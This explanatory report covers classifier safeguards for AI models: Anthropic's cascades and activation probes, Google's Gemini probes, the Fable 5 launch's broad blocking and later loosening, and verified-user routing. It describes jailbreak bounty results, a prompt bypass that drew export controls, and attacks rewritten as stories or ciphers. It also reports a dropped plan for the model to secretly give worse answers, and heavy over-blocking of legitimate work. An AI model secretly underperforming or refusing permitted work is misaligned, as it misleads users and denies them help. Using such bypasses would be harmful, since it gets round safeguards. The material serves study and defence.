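Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running the best classifier on everything would waste compute. Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it, with about a third of the size and compute. The smaller classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the better classifier, which makes the decision. Since a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, the team could set the first classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly all the attacks they had on file.

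About 10% of traffic went to the second stage. If running the second stage on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Screening alone therefore roughly halves the bill. The reported saving over the exchange classifier was larger, at 5.4 times, because the team had also switched to newer models and improved the software that runs them. Those changes accounted for a threefold reduction, more than the cascade itself.

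Robustness stayed about the same, with 0.0088 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. Nobody in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### A probe with a loss that punishes false alarms

With three quarters of the cost in the first stage, the obvious next step was to make that stage cheaper. While Claude reads a prompt and writes an answer, it computes internal activations, long lists of numbers at each layer and token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up:

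z_t = v · a_t + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here a_t contains the activations from all layers at token t, and training sets the weights v and the constant b. The guarded model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

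Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. The 2026 team made two changes to how the probe learns, both meant to reduce false alarms.

The first is logit smoothing. (The score z_t is a logit, a probability on a scale that runs from minus to plus infinity.) During training, the probe uses the average of the last 16 scores:

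z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

One odd word can produce a high score at a single token, but raising the average takes a run of suspicious tokens. In deployment, the system uses a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this kind of average requires storing only one number.

The other change is a softmax-weighted loss. The training data has one label for each exchange, y = 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and a harmless exchange may begin with the very same ones. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead used

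loss = sum over t of u_t × L(y, z̄_t)

u_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / sum over s of exp(z̄_s / τ)

where L is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights favor high scores. Tokens with a high score receive nearly all the weight.

As an invented example, suppose an exchange has 100 scored positions. The smoothed score is −5 at 99 of them, a probability of harm under 1%, and +3 at the other, a probability of 95%. The +3 score gets about 97% of the weight.

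| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.04 | 2.95 |
| Harmful | 4.96 | 0.21 |

If the exchange is harmless, the single false alarm produces a loss about 80 times as large as it would with equal weights. This heavy penalty is appropriate because one high score is enough to cut off the user's answer. If the exchange is harmful, the high score is correct, and the harmless scores at the other 99 positions add very little to the loss. Weighting by the size of the score regardless of its sign would not work, because it would penalize the probe for confidently scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

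The finished probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work the team had never used in training. It beat the small classifier from the first stage of the cascade and nearly matched the Haiku-sized one. Removing the smoothing, removing the weighting, or using fewer layers made it worse.

### Averaging the probe and the classifier

In the final system, the probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange as well, and the system decides on a weighted average:

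final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores helps when the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less in their scores on jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did. In an invented example, the system blocks anything with a weighted average above 0, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. A harmless chemistry question might score +2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier, for an average of −0.7, so the user gets an answer. A well-disguised attack might score +5 and −2, for an average of 1.85, so the system blocks it even though the classifier alone would have let it through.

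The first stage passed 5.5% of traffic to the second check and only 0.05% was refused, so the second check cleared about 99% of the exchanges that had looked suspicious. By the same arithmetic as before, with a first stage that uses almost no compute, the average is 0.055 units of compute per exchange instead of 0.43. That is about an eighth as much, which matches the saving the team reports.

### The four systems compared

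| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

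Cunningham and colleagues' headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the last-generation system they set out to replace, the reduction is about 29-fold.

The original overhead was 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8% of the cost of running the guarded model, close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. Neither figure is exact. The 0.8% is approximate because the last-generation system in the table is a later build than the one with the 23.7% overhead. Anthropic's 1% applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4, while the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to a cheaper model's cost, but even a few percent would be far below 23.7%.

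The evidence that robustness improved is weaker than the falling rates suggest. If the production system had been as vulnerable as the last generation, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and attackers would have found one or none about one time in nine by chance. The campaigns also differed, since the team replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through. However, other evidence also suggests that robustness improved. The one successful attack on the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest success against any of the other systems, and no attack got detailed answers to all eight questions. It seems safe to say that compute fell without a loss of robustness.

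Testing at this level adds to the developer's costs. The last campaign took an estimated 1,736 hours of skilled work, and the top reward was \$35,000.

### How far refusals fell

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, so about 93% of the drop came before Anthropic added the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. The later fall, from 0.073% to 0.050%, cut the rate by about a third.

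The 0.38-point figure is also a weak baseline because it is not statistically significant and measures something different from the later figures. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, which produces a lower rate for the same classifier and so makes the improvement look larger. Two other differences make it look smaller. The 0.38 points include only refusals that Claude would not have made anyway, whereas the 0.05% includes every flag. The earlier figure also covers only chemical weapons, and the early version that covered all four fields refused 1.74%. For a filter of that breadth, the improvement may be larger than Anthropic's comparison implies.

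Stricter limits on false positives probably explain much of the early fall in refusals. In 2025, the team allowed the classifiers to flag up to 5% of single-question WildChat conversations and to raise the refusal rate in longer ones by up to half a percentage point. In 2026, they set the blocking thresholds so that the classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat. Neither paper reports testing the 2025 system and its 2026 successors on the same attacks, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from improving the trade-off between robustness and false refusals, and how much came from accepting less robustness.

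The team fixed the rate on WildChat, which held false positives roughly constant, and looked for improvements in robustness and compute. Refusals were therefore unlikely to fall much between the four systems in the table, which makes it less surprising that the production system refuses about 40% more often than the cascade before it (0.050% against 0.036%).

Part of that increase may come from the probe. When both were set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. WildChat is mostly everyday conversation, so a classifier can meet that target and still do worse on science. Cunningham and colleagues do not report the size of the difference, and they give no new figures for GPQA or for chemistry conversations. Scientists had the highest refusal rates in 2025, and the 2026 results do not show whether those rates have fallen.

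Different traffic could also explain the increase. The figures for the earlier systems come from their first week in production, while the production system's figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking anything. The difference between 0.036% and 0.050% is 140 refusals per million queries, which matters mainly if those refusals all fall on the same few people.

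### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for a different problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes filters designed to block help with cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble those that programmers and security staff make in their ordinary work. The filters check only the prompts. The results led Google to deploy probes in its Gemini products.

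The researchers set the threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks, or 25 points of false alarms on security questions. Security professionals face more false alarms than other users under this formula, as chemists did under Anthropic's first system, but here the developer explicitly chose that outcome.

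The selected results below compare Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier, with three kinds of probe. The long prompts are harmless or harmful requests embedded in code, and the harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | False alarms: ordinary coding | False alarms: security questions | False alarms: long prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long prompts | Missed: attacks rewritten as stories |
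|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Linear probe, average score | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |

Simple probes work poorly on long prompts. A probe that averages its scores over the entire prompt misses 99% of short attacks hidden among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, because the harmless tokens dilute the average. A probe that acts on the highest score finds the attack, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. The linear probe that used the highest moving average flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

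That probe is similar to Anthropic's, but Google's researchers trained it on average scores and used the highest score only when running it, so training had not penalized isolated high scores. Cunningham and colleagues' weighted loss does penalize them, which may be why their probe could use the highest score without causing as many refusals. Google did not test that loss or a probe that uses every layer. Anthropic cut off its test exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so its published comparison does not cover prompts as long as Google's.

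Google's selected probe computes a weighted average for each ten-token window and uses the highest average. It handled long prompts well after training only on short ones. Training a probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error but cost 22 times as much.

The cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, the system flags those above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more than the best share made the results worse, because Flash then replaced some correct probe decisions with wrong ones. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, two companies working on different models and different kinds of misuse both found that a probe and a language model work better together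 than either does alone, and that the combination uses a small fraction of the compute needed to run the language model on every prompt.

Google's results against adaptive attackers are less encouraging. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%. The researchers write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They also had no equivalent of Anthropic's long bounty campaigns, so the filter that achieves these savings remains largely untested against determined people.

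## Claude Fable 5: a public release with deliberately broad blocking

In its 2026 research, Anthropic set its blocking classifiers to flag only 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. On June 9 of that year, it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers set to flag far more. They sent almost every biology question and much security work to an older model. Three days after the release, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. The model returned in July with a stricter security classifier, and Anthropic loosened the safeguards in August, September and November. The company has published much more about how far blocking fell than about whether more harmful requests now get through.

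### The June launch

Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure could use Mythos 5, which lacks the security safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answers instead.

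Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at practical science. In one test, models of this class, with no training for the task, beat specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability could help gene therapists, who use modified viruses to carry genes into cells, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

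Anthropic knew that the broad classifier would block many legitimate questions. It explained in August that it accepted this because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. If that is right, the broad classifier left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, since they could not have used Fable 5 during those weeks in either case and still had Opus 4.8. Programmers and analysts got the new model sooner. This argument becomes weaker the longer a temporary block stays in place. It also assumes that a release with a narrower filter would have been too dangerous, which outsiders can't easily check.

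The launch safeguards did well in tests, though the tests were short. In a bounty program, people spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief initial session. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 standalone harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defenses, and it complied with none of them, including those disguised with any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

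The safeguards also had drawbacks that refusal rates don't measure. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers, to investigate new attacks and false alarms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

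### What a flagged user gets

When a classifier blocks Fable 5, users of Anthropic's own apps automatically get an answer from Opus 4.8. Programmers who connect the model to other software through the API get a refusal unless they ask for a fallback with every request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for these programmers, that Anthropic tuned the safeguards "first for robustness" and that ordinary technical work sometimes triggers them.

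One false alarm can switch the rest of a conversation from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The flagged text stays in the history and would trigger the classifier again if the conversation went back to Fable 5, so the API sends later turns straight to Opus 4.8. When several AI agents work on one job, only the agent that triggered the classifier switches models, so a weaker model may do one part of the job while Fable 5 does the rest.

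Anthropic covers part of the cost of switching a blocked conversation from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. It doesn't charge for reading a prompt that the classifiers block before Fable 5 has written anything. Opus 4.8 then has to read the conversation from the beginning. Anthropic normally charges 1.25 or 2 times the standard input price to store that text for reuse, but after a fallback it charges a tenth of the standard price. Programmers who handle the fallback in their own software have to claim this discount within five minutes.

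Anthropic reported at launch that under 5% of sessions, on average, involve a fallback to Opus 4.8. This figure counts each such session once, however many answers Opus 4.8 writes in it. Counting by session is informative because a single flag can last for the whole conversation, but it doesn't distinguish a chat in which Opus 4.8 wrote one answer from a day of research in which it wrote nearly all of them.

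### How unevenly the blocks fell

Independent testers had only a few days with Fable 5 before Anthropic withdrew it, and the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collected their results. Some testers let Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions and graded the two models' combined answers. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, did this too, but also published scores that counted each block as a failure.

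| Test | Share blocked | Score with Opus 4.8 filling in | Score with blocks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% of tasks | 64.9 | not given |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% of tasks | 22.0% | not given |
| Vals Index | not given | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | at least 37.6% of questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The 37.6% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is the difference between the two scores beside it. It represents the share of questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. If Opus 4.8 got about 93% of the blocked questions right, the classifiers blocked about 40% of the test. Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 26% of GPQA, but they were meant to cover a much narrower field.

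Counting blocks as failures made almost no difference to Fable 5's result on Vals AI's overall index, but it moved the model from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and security questions. An average over many kinds of work can therefore be high even when people in two fields can hardly use the model. Anthropic's 5% is also an average over many kinds of work, and the tests contain far more science than everyday traffic does, so the testers' much higher rates do not contradict it.

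A false alarm does little harm when the question falls back to an older model that can answer it. A student who asked the GPQA questions in Anthropic's app, which has this fallback, would have got a correct answer about 93% of the time, whichever model wrote it. A program without the fallback would have returned no answer to about two in five of the questions.

Agents' Last Exam sets long, difficult tasks that an AI agent has to finish by itself. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, often partway through. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, since the safeguards mostly interrupted scientific ones. If Opus 4.8 helped with 35% of the tasks, the combined score should have been 21.0%, but the evaluators reported 22.0%. Both figures are below the 24.0% scored by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model.

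### Complaints and a hidden downgrade

Ordinary users ran into the blocks with much simpler questions. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and being downgraded to the older model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later in the summer the over-blocking had become a running joke, with one observer writing that the model still refused to explain how babies are made. Users also complained that sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

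The sharpest criticism concerned a safeguard that Anthropic described on page 13 of the system card, the document that covers a model's tests and risks. Fable 5 would give subtly worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, and users would not be able to see this. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and others worried that it would interfere with academic research and with attempts to measure what the model could do.

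Hidden degradation makes false positives much harder to deal with. A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the question, switch models or complain. A researcher who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model misunderstood, the problem was too hard, or a classifier mistook the project for a competitor's. Anthropic also loses the complaints it could use to estimate how often the classifier is wrong. If some answers are secretly made worse, users also have reason to distrust the others.

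Anthropic dropped the plan late on the day after launch. It said Fable 5 would instead switch openly to Opus 4.8 for these requests, and it revised the system card to match. But the visible fallback can still be easy to miss. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been grading.

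### The export-control order

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the government's move an escalation in the use of export controls against advanced AI models.

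According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the reason was that researchers at Amazon had found a way to word prompts so that Fable 5 would identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work.

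Anthropic trained a new classifier against the bypass anyway. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

The 99% is recall on a single known technique, so it is weak evidence of recall on new ones. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

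If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the new classifier added very little protection while causing more false alarms for programmers, since an attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model. The classifier did get Anthropic permission to sell the product again. The company has an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but Amazon and the government were able to check its claim about weaker models.

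### The safety margin

Anthropic's defense of its safeguards depends on the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

Suppose each request has a true level of danger from 0 to 100, and requests above 50 could help an attacker. Suppose also that a classifier with a narrow margin blocks anything that looks more dangerous than 45, while one with a wide margin blocks anything that looks more dangerous than 25. If an attacker finds a trick that makes any request look 15 points safer, requests with a true level of up to 60 get past the narrow-margin classifier, including some that could help the attacker. Only requests up to 40 get past the wide-margin classifier, and those are probably harmless. The drawback of the wide margin is that it also blocks honest requests between 25 and 45, which the narrow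 margin would allow.

Anthropic calls this kind of bypass a minor jailbreak, to distinguish it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behavior, and from a universal jailbreak. In the invented example, a universal jailbreak might make every request look 60 points safer, so requests with a true level of up to 85 would get past even the wide margin. The margin helps against small tricks but does little against large ones. For example, a request in a cipher that the classifier can't read may look harmless whatever it asks for.

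A company can widen a safety margin immediately by lowering the classifier's blocking threshold, without any new training. But the whole burden falls on legitimate users, who have more of their harmless requests blocked.

A wide margin also gives critics more apparent failures to find, because the classifier blocks more harmless requests that someone could then get past it. A successful bypass looks like a failed safeguard even if the answer was safe. According to Anthropic, this happened with the Amazon report.

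### Four categories of security work

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the security tasks that its classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
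| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that existing tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, studying how malware works | Allow |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the skill. The safety margin overlaps mainly with low-risk dual use, and the Amazon technique seems to belong there too, since other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The new false alarms in July were on routine coding and debugging, which are benign uses that the classifiers were never supposed to block. To close a gap in a category it doesn't consider very worrying, Anthropic made the classifier block more benign work, where blocking does the least good.

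High-risk work causes a different difficulty. A security firm hired to test a bank's defenses asks for the same things as a criminal who wants to rob the bank. Anthropic writes that they differ in who is doing the work and who authorized it, and a prompt rarely contains reliable evidence of either. As in the constructed example of Tsipras and colleagues, the two groups overlap, so no classifier that reads only the text can separate them, however large it is.

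In the same document, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily other people could find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, regardless of the other three factors. For example, a jailbreak could have been severe if it had led a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, before anyone else did. The flaw became public in December 2021, and the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

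By this standard, the bypass that led the government to restrict Fable 5 would probably have scored zero too. The scale is an early draft by a company that would benefit from its adoption, although Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it. If a shared scale led governments and customers to stop treating every bypass as an emergency, developers would have less reason to block harmless requests to prevent bypasses.

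### The August biology update

Biology remained almost entirely blocked until August 7, when Anthropic updated the classifier. The company reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. Fable 5 could now usually help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study for a biology class, and give doctors and nurses more support. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so Anthropic said professional biologists and drug developers could not yet rely on it.

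The fallback for flagged biology questions had also improved, from Claude Opus 4.8 to the newer Claude Opus 5. Users who still got a false alarm therefore probably lost less by it, and the 85% figure does not include this benefit.

Suppose Fable 5 had 100 biology fallbacks in some period before the update and 15 in a similar period afterwards. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, those 15 include all the dual-use and harmful requests, so at least 85 of the original 100 were requests that the company was willing to answer by August. The same calculation with real traffic would have to account for biologists who gave up on Fable 5 after launch.

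Anthropic later described the same 85% differently. The August post had applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, says the safeguards fire 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". If the later wording is accurate, the total number of fallbacks fell by less than 85%, and blocks on research questions, such as a geneticist's, may hardly have changed.

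### A better classifier or a narrower target

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier at the same time. Either step could have reduced the number of blocks.

The change in the rules probably explains most of the reduction. At launch, the classifier was meant to block almost all biology, so a downgrade for "What is protein?" was close to what its designers intended. Under those rules, even a perfectly accurate classifier would have blocked many students and patients.

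The new rules, however, required a better classifier, because it is harder to separate a patient's question about a viral infection from a virologist's question about what makes the virus spread than to recognize that a question is about biology. Anthropic's claim that the classifier improved at this is plausible, since harmless topics close to the forbidden ones had helped its earlier classifiers too. Anthropic may not have narrowed its definition of harm at all. It still wanted to block dual-use research, and gave up mostly the safety margin around that research.

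That margin was meant to stop small jailbreaks from working. On the invented scale, moving the threshold from 25 back to 45 lets the 15-point trick get requests that could help an attacker past the classifier, unless the new classifier is also harder to trick. Besides leaving out recall, the August post includes no results from people trying to break the new version and no comparison of the two classifiers on the same attacks. Testing both versions on one set of labeled requests, half of them disguised, would have answered most of the question.

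### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, and reported fewer blocks each time. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Version | Reported change in blocking | Compared with | Published evidence about missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
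| Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer security interventions per Claude Code session | Fable 5's previous security safeguards | Internal and outside testers found no critical-severity jailbreak |
| Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks overall (security 60%, biology 40%) | Fable 5.1 | Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before |

In September, Anthropic said that some of the improvement came from a change in what it allows. Fable 5.1 may search for software vulnerabilities, except in compiled programs, but it may not write exploits for them. In July, Anthropic had classed some of this work as high-risk and deliberately blocked it. The announcement describes the result both as 60% fewer false positives and as 60% fewer interventions, but interventions that followed the old rules were not mistakes at the time. A change in the rules also accounts for some of the drop in biology.

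Together, two successive cuts of 60% would leave security blocks at roughly 16% of their earlier level, and cuts of 85% and 40% would leave biology blocks at roughly 9%. These totals are uncertain because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and traffic. The security baseline probably also includes the July classifier, which had raised the number of false alarms, so the fall since the June launch may be smaller. Anthropic gave only relative reductions, without the underlying rates, so readers can't use them to update the original figure of 5% of sessions.

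The November figures also allow an estimate of how the remaining blocks divide between security and biology. Assuming other kinds were rare, security must have accounted for about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks for cuts of 60% in security and 40% in biology to average 55%. After the update, security's share would have fallen to about two thirds, and biology's would have risen from a quarter to a third.

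The published benchmark scores measure the safeguards' effect on performance more directly, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though other Claude models completed the tasks that the safeguards interrupted. On a related test of scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, a gap well within the margin of error that Anthropic had reported for that test in September. The Terminal-Bench gap is larger than most of the losses in clean performance that researchers have found when hardening text classifiers, and it affects customers who may have no interest in security. Some of that gap may be due to chance, and the two tests are too different to show whether the safeguards' effect shrank between versions.

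In November, Anthropic still used Opus 4.8 as the fallback for security questions, as it had in June. Fable had improved twice since then, so each remaining false alarm probably led to a larger drop in answer quality than at launch. A better fallback would reduce that drop, but it would also give more help to attackers whose requests the classifier had correctly flagged.

After the November update, Fable 5.2 still blocked penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Students and patients had been the easiest users to unblock because their questions differ from an attacker's. Penetration testers and virologists often ask the same questions an attacker would, so Anthropic checks who is asking and offers approved organizations access to Mythos with fewer restrictions.

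## Request routing and verified-user programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both loosen their safeguards for users they have approved. This lowers false positives for those users even if the classifier stays the same, because a suspicious request from a known security team is less likely to be an attack than the same request from a stranger. To get this access, applicants have to prove who they are, wait for a decision and accept monitoring, and some people cannot apply at all.

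### How OpenAI screens and reroutes requests

OpenAI's system cards describe a two-step check for biological misuse. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower monitor, a reasoning language model, decides whether the content is dangerous. As in Anthropic's cascade, the check that takes more compute runs on only a small part of the traffic, but OpenAI's first step detects a topic rather than harm. Biology homework therefore triggers the second check, not a refusal. By contrast, Fable 5's classifier at launch came close to blocking on topic alone.

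The system stops a harmful request only if both steps flag it, so a miss at either step lets the request through. Suppose the classifier recognizes 98% of dangerous conversations as biology and the monitor catches 90% of those. Together they catch 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%. False-positive rates also multiply. If 2% of harmless traffic is about biology and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of that portion, the overall false-positive rate is 0.02%. But a biologist whose questions all reach the monitor faces a rate of 1%.

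OpenAI has sent flagged security requests to less capable models since GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026. It tells users that its systems may block, slow or reroute a request. The model itself may also decline to help. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses advanced security requests. Users who believe that OpenAI has wrongly blocked defensive work can report it to support staff or apply for looser safeguards.

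### What identity adds to a classifier's score

Because attackers and defenders can send identical requests, the security newsletter AppSecSanta (2026) argues, a developer also needs evidence about who is asking. Bayes' rule shows how much that evidence is worth:

odds of harm after seeing the score = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If 1 in 100,000 requests from unverified users is harmful, a request whose score has a likelihood ratio of 100 has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If only 1 in 10 million requests from verified users is harmful, the same request with the same score has about a 0.001% chance when it comes from a verified user. A developer who blocks everything with a risk above 0.05% would block the request from the unverified user and answer it for the verified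 one.

In effect, the same risk limit gives each group a different threshold. A request reaches the 0.05% limit at a likelihood ratio of 50 if the user is unverified and 5,000 if the user is verified. How many false alarms this removes depends on the classifier. The table assumes that each group sends 10 million requests and that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width, centered four standard deviations apart. All the figures are invented.

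| Users | Blocks at a likelihood ratio of | Harmful requests sent | Harmful requests missed, on average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 50 | 100 | 15 | 14,500 |
| Verified, same threshold | 50 | 1 | 0.15 | 14,500 |
| Verified, own threshold | 5,000 | 1 | 0.55 | 180 |

Raising the threshold for verified users prevents about 14,300 false alarms but causes the classifier to miss 0.4 more attacks on average. Recall in this group drops from 85% to 45%, which would be alarming for the general public but matters little when there is only one harmful request to find. The developer has moved to a different point on the classifier's ROC curve for verified users and left the threshold unchanged for everyone else.

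Real security professionals would gain more than the table suggests. Their legitimate requests look far more like attacks than the average person's do, so a single threshold would give them many more than 14,500 false alarms. Part of their gain also comes from a change of rules. Anthropic blocks penetration testing for the general public but permits it for approved testers, so many of the blocks that approval removes were intentional.

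The same reasoning can count against a user. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off several researchers whose work resembled research on biological weapons. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explains that such research can be legitimate and that Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. It acted because they had also hidden their location and the purpose of their work. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that the company banned some accounts and limited suspicious ones to older models. An honest virologist who hides her location because Claude isn't available in her country would look much the same to Anthropic.

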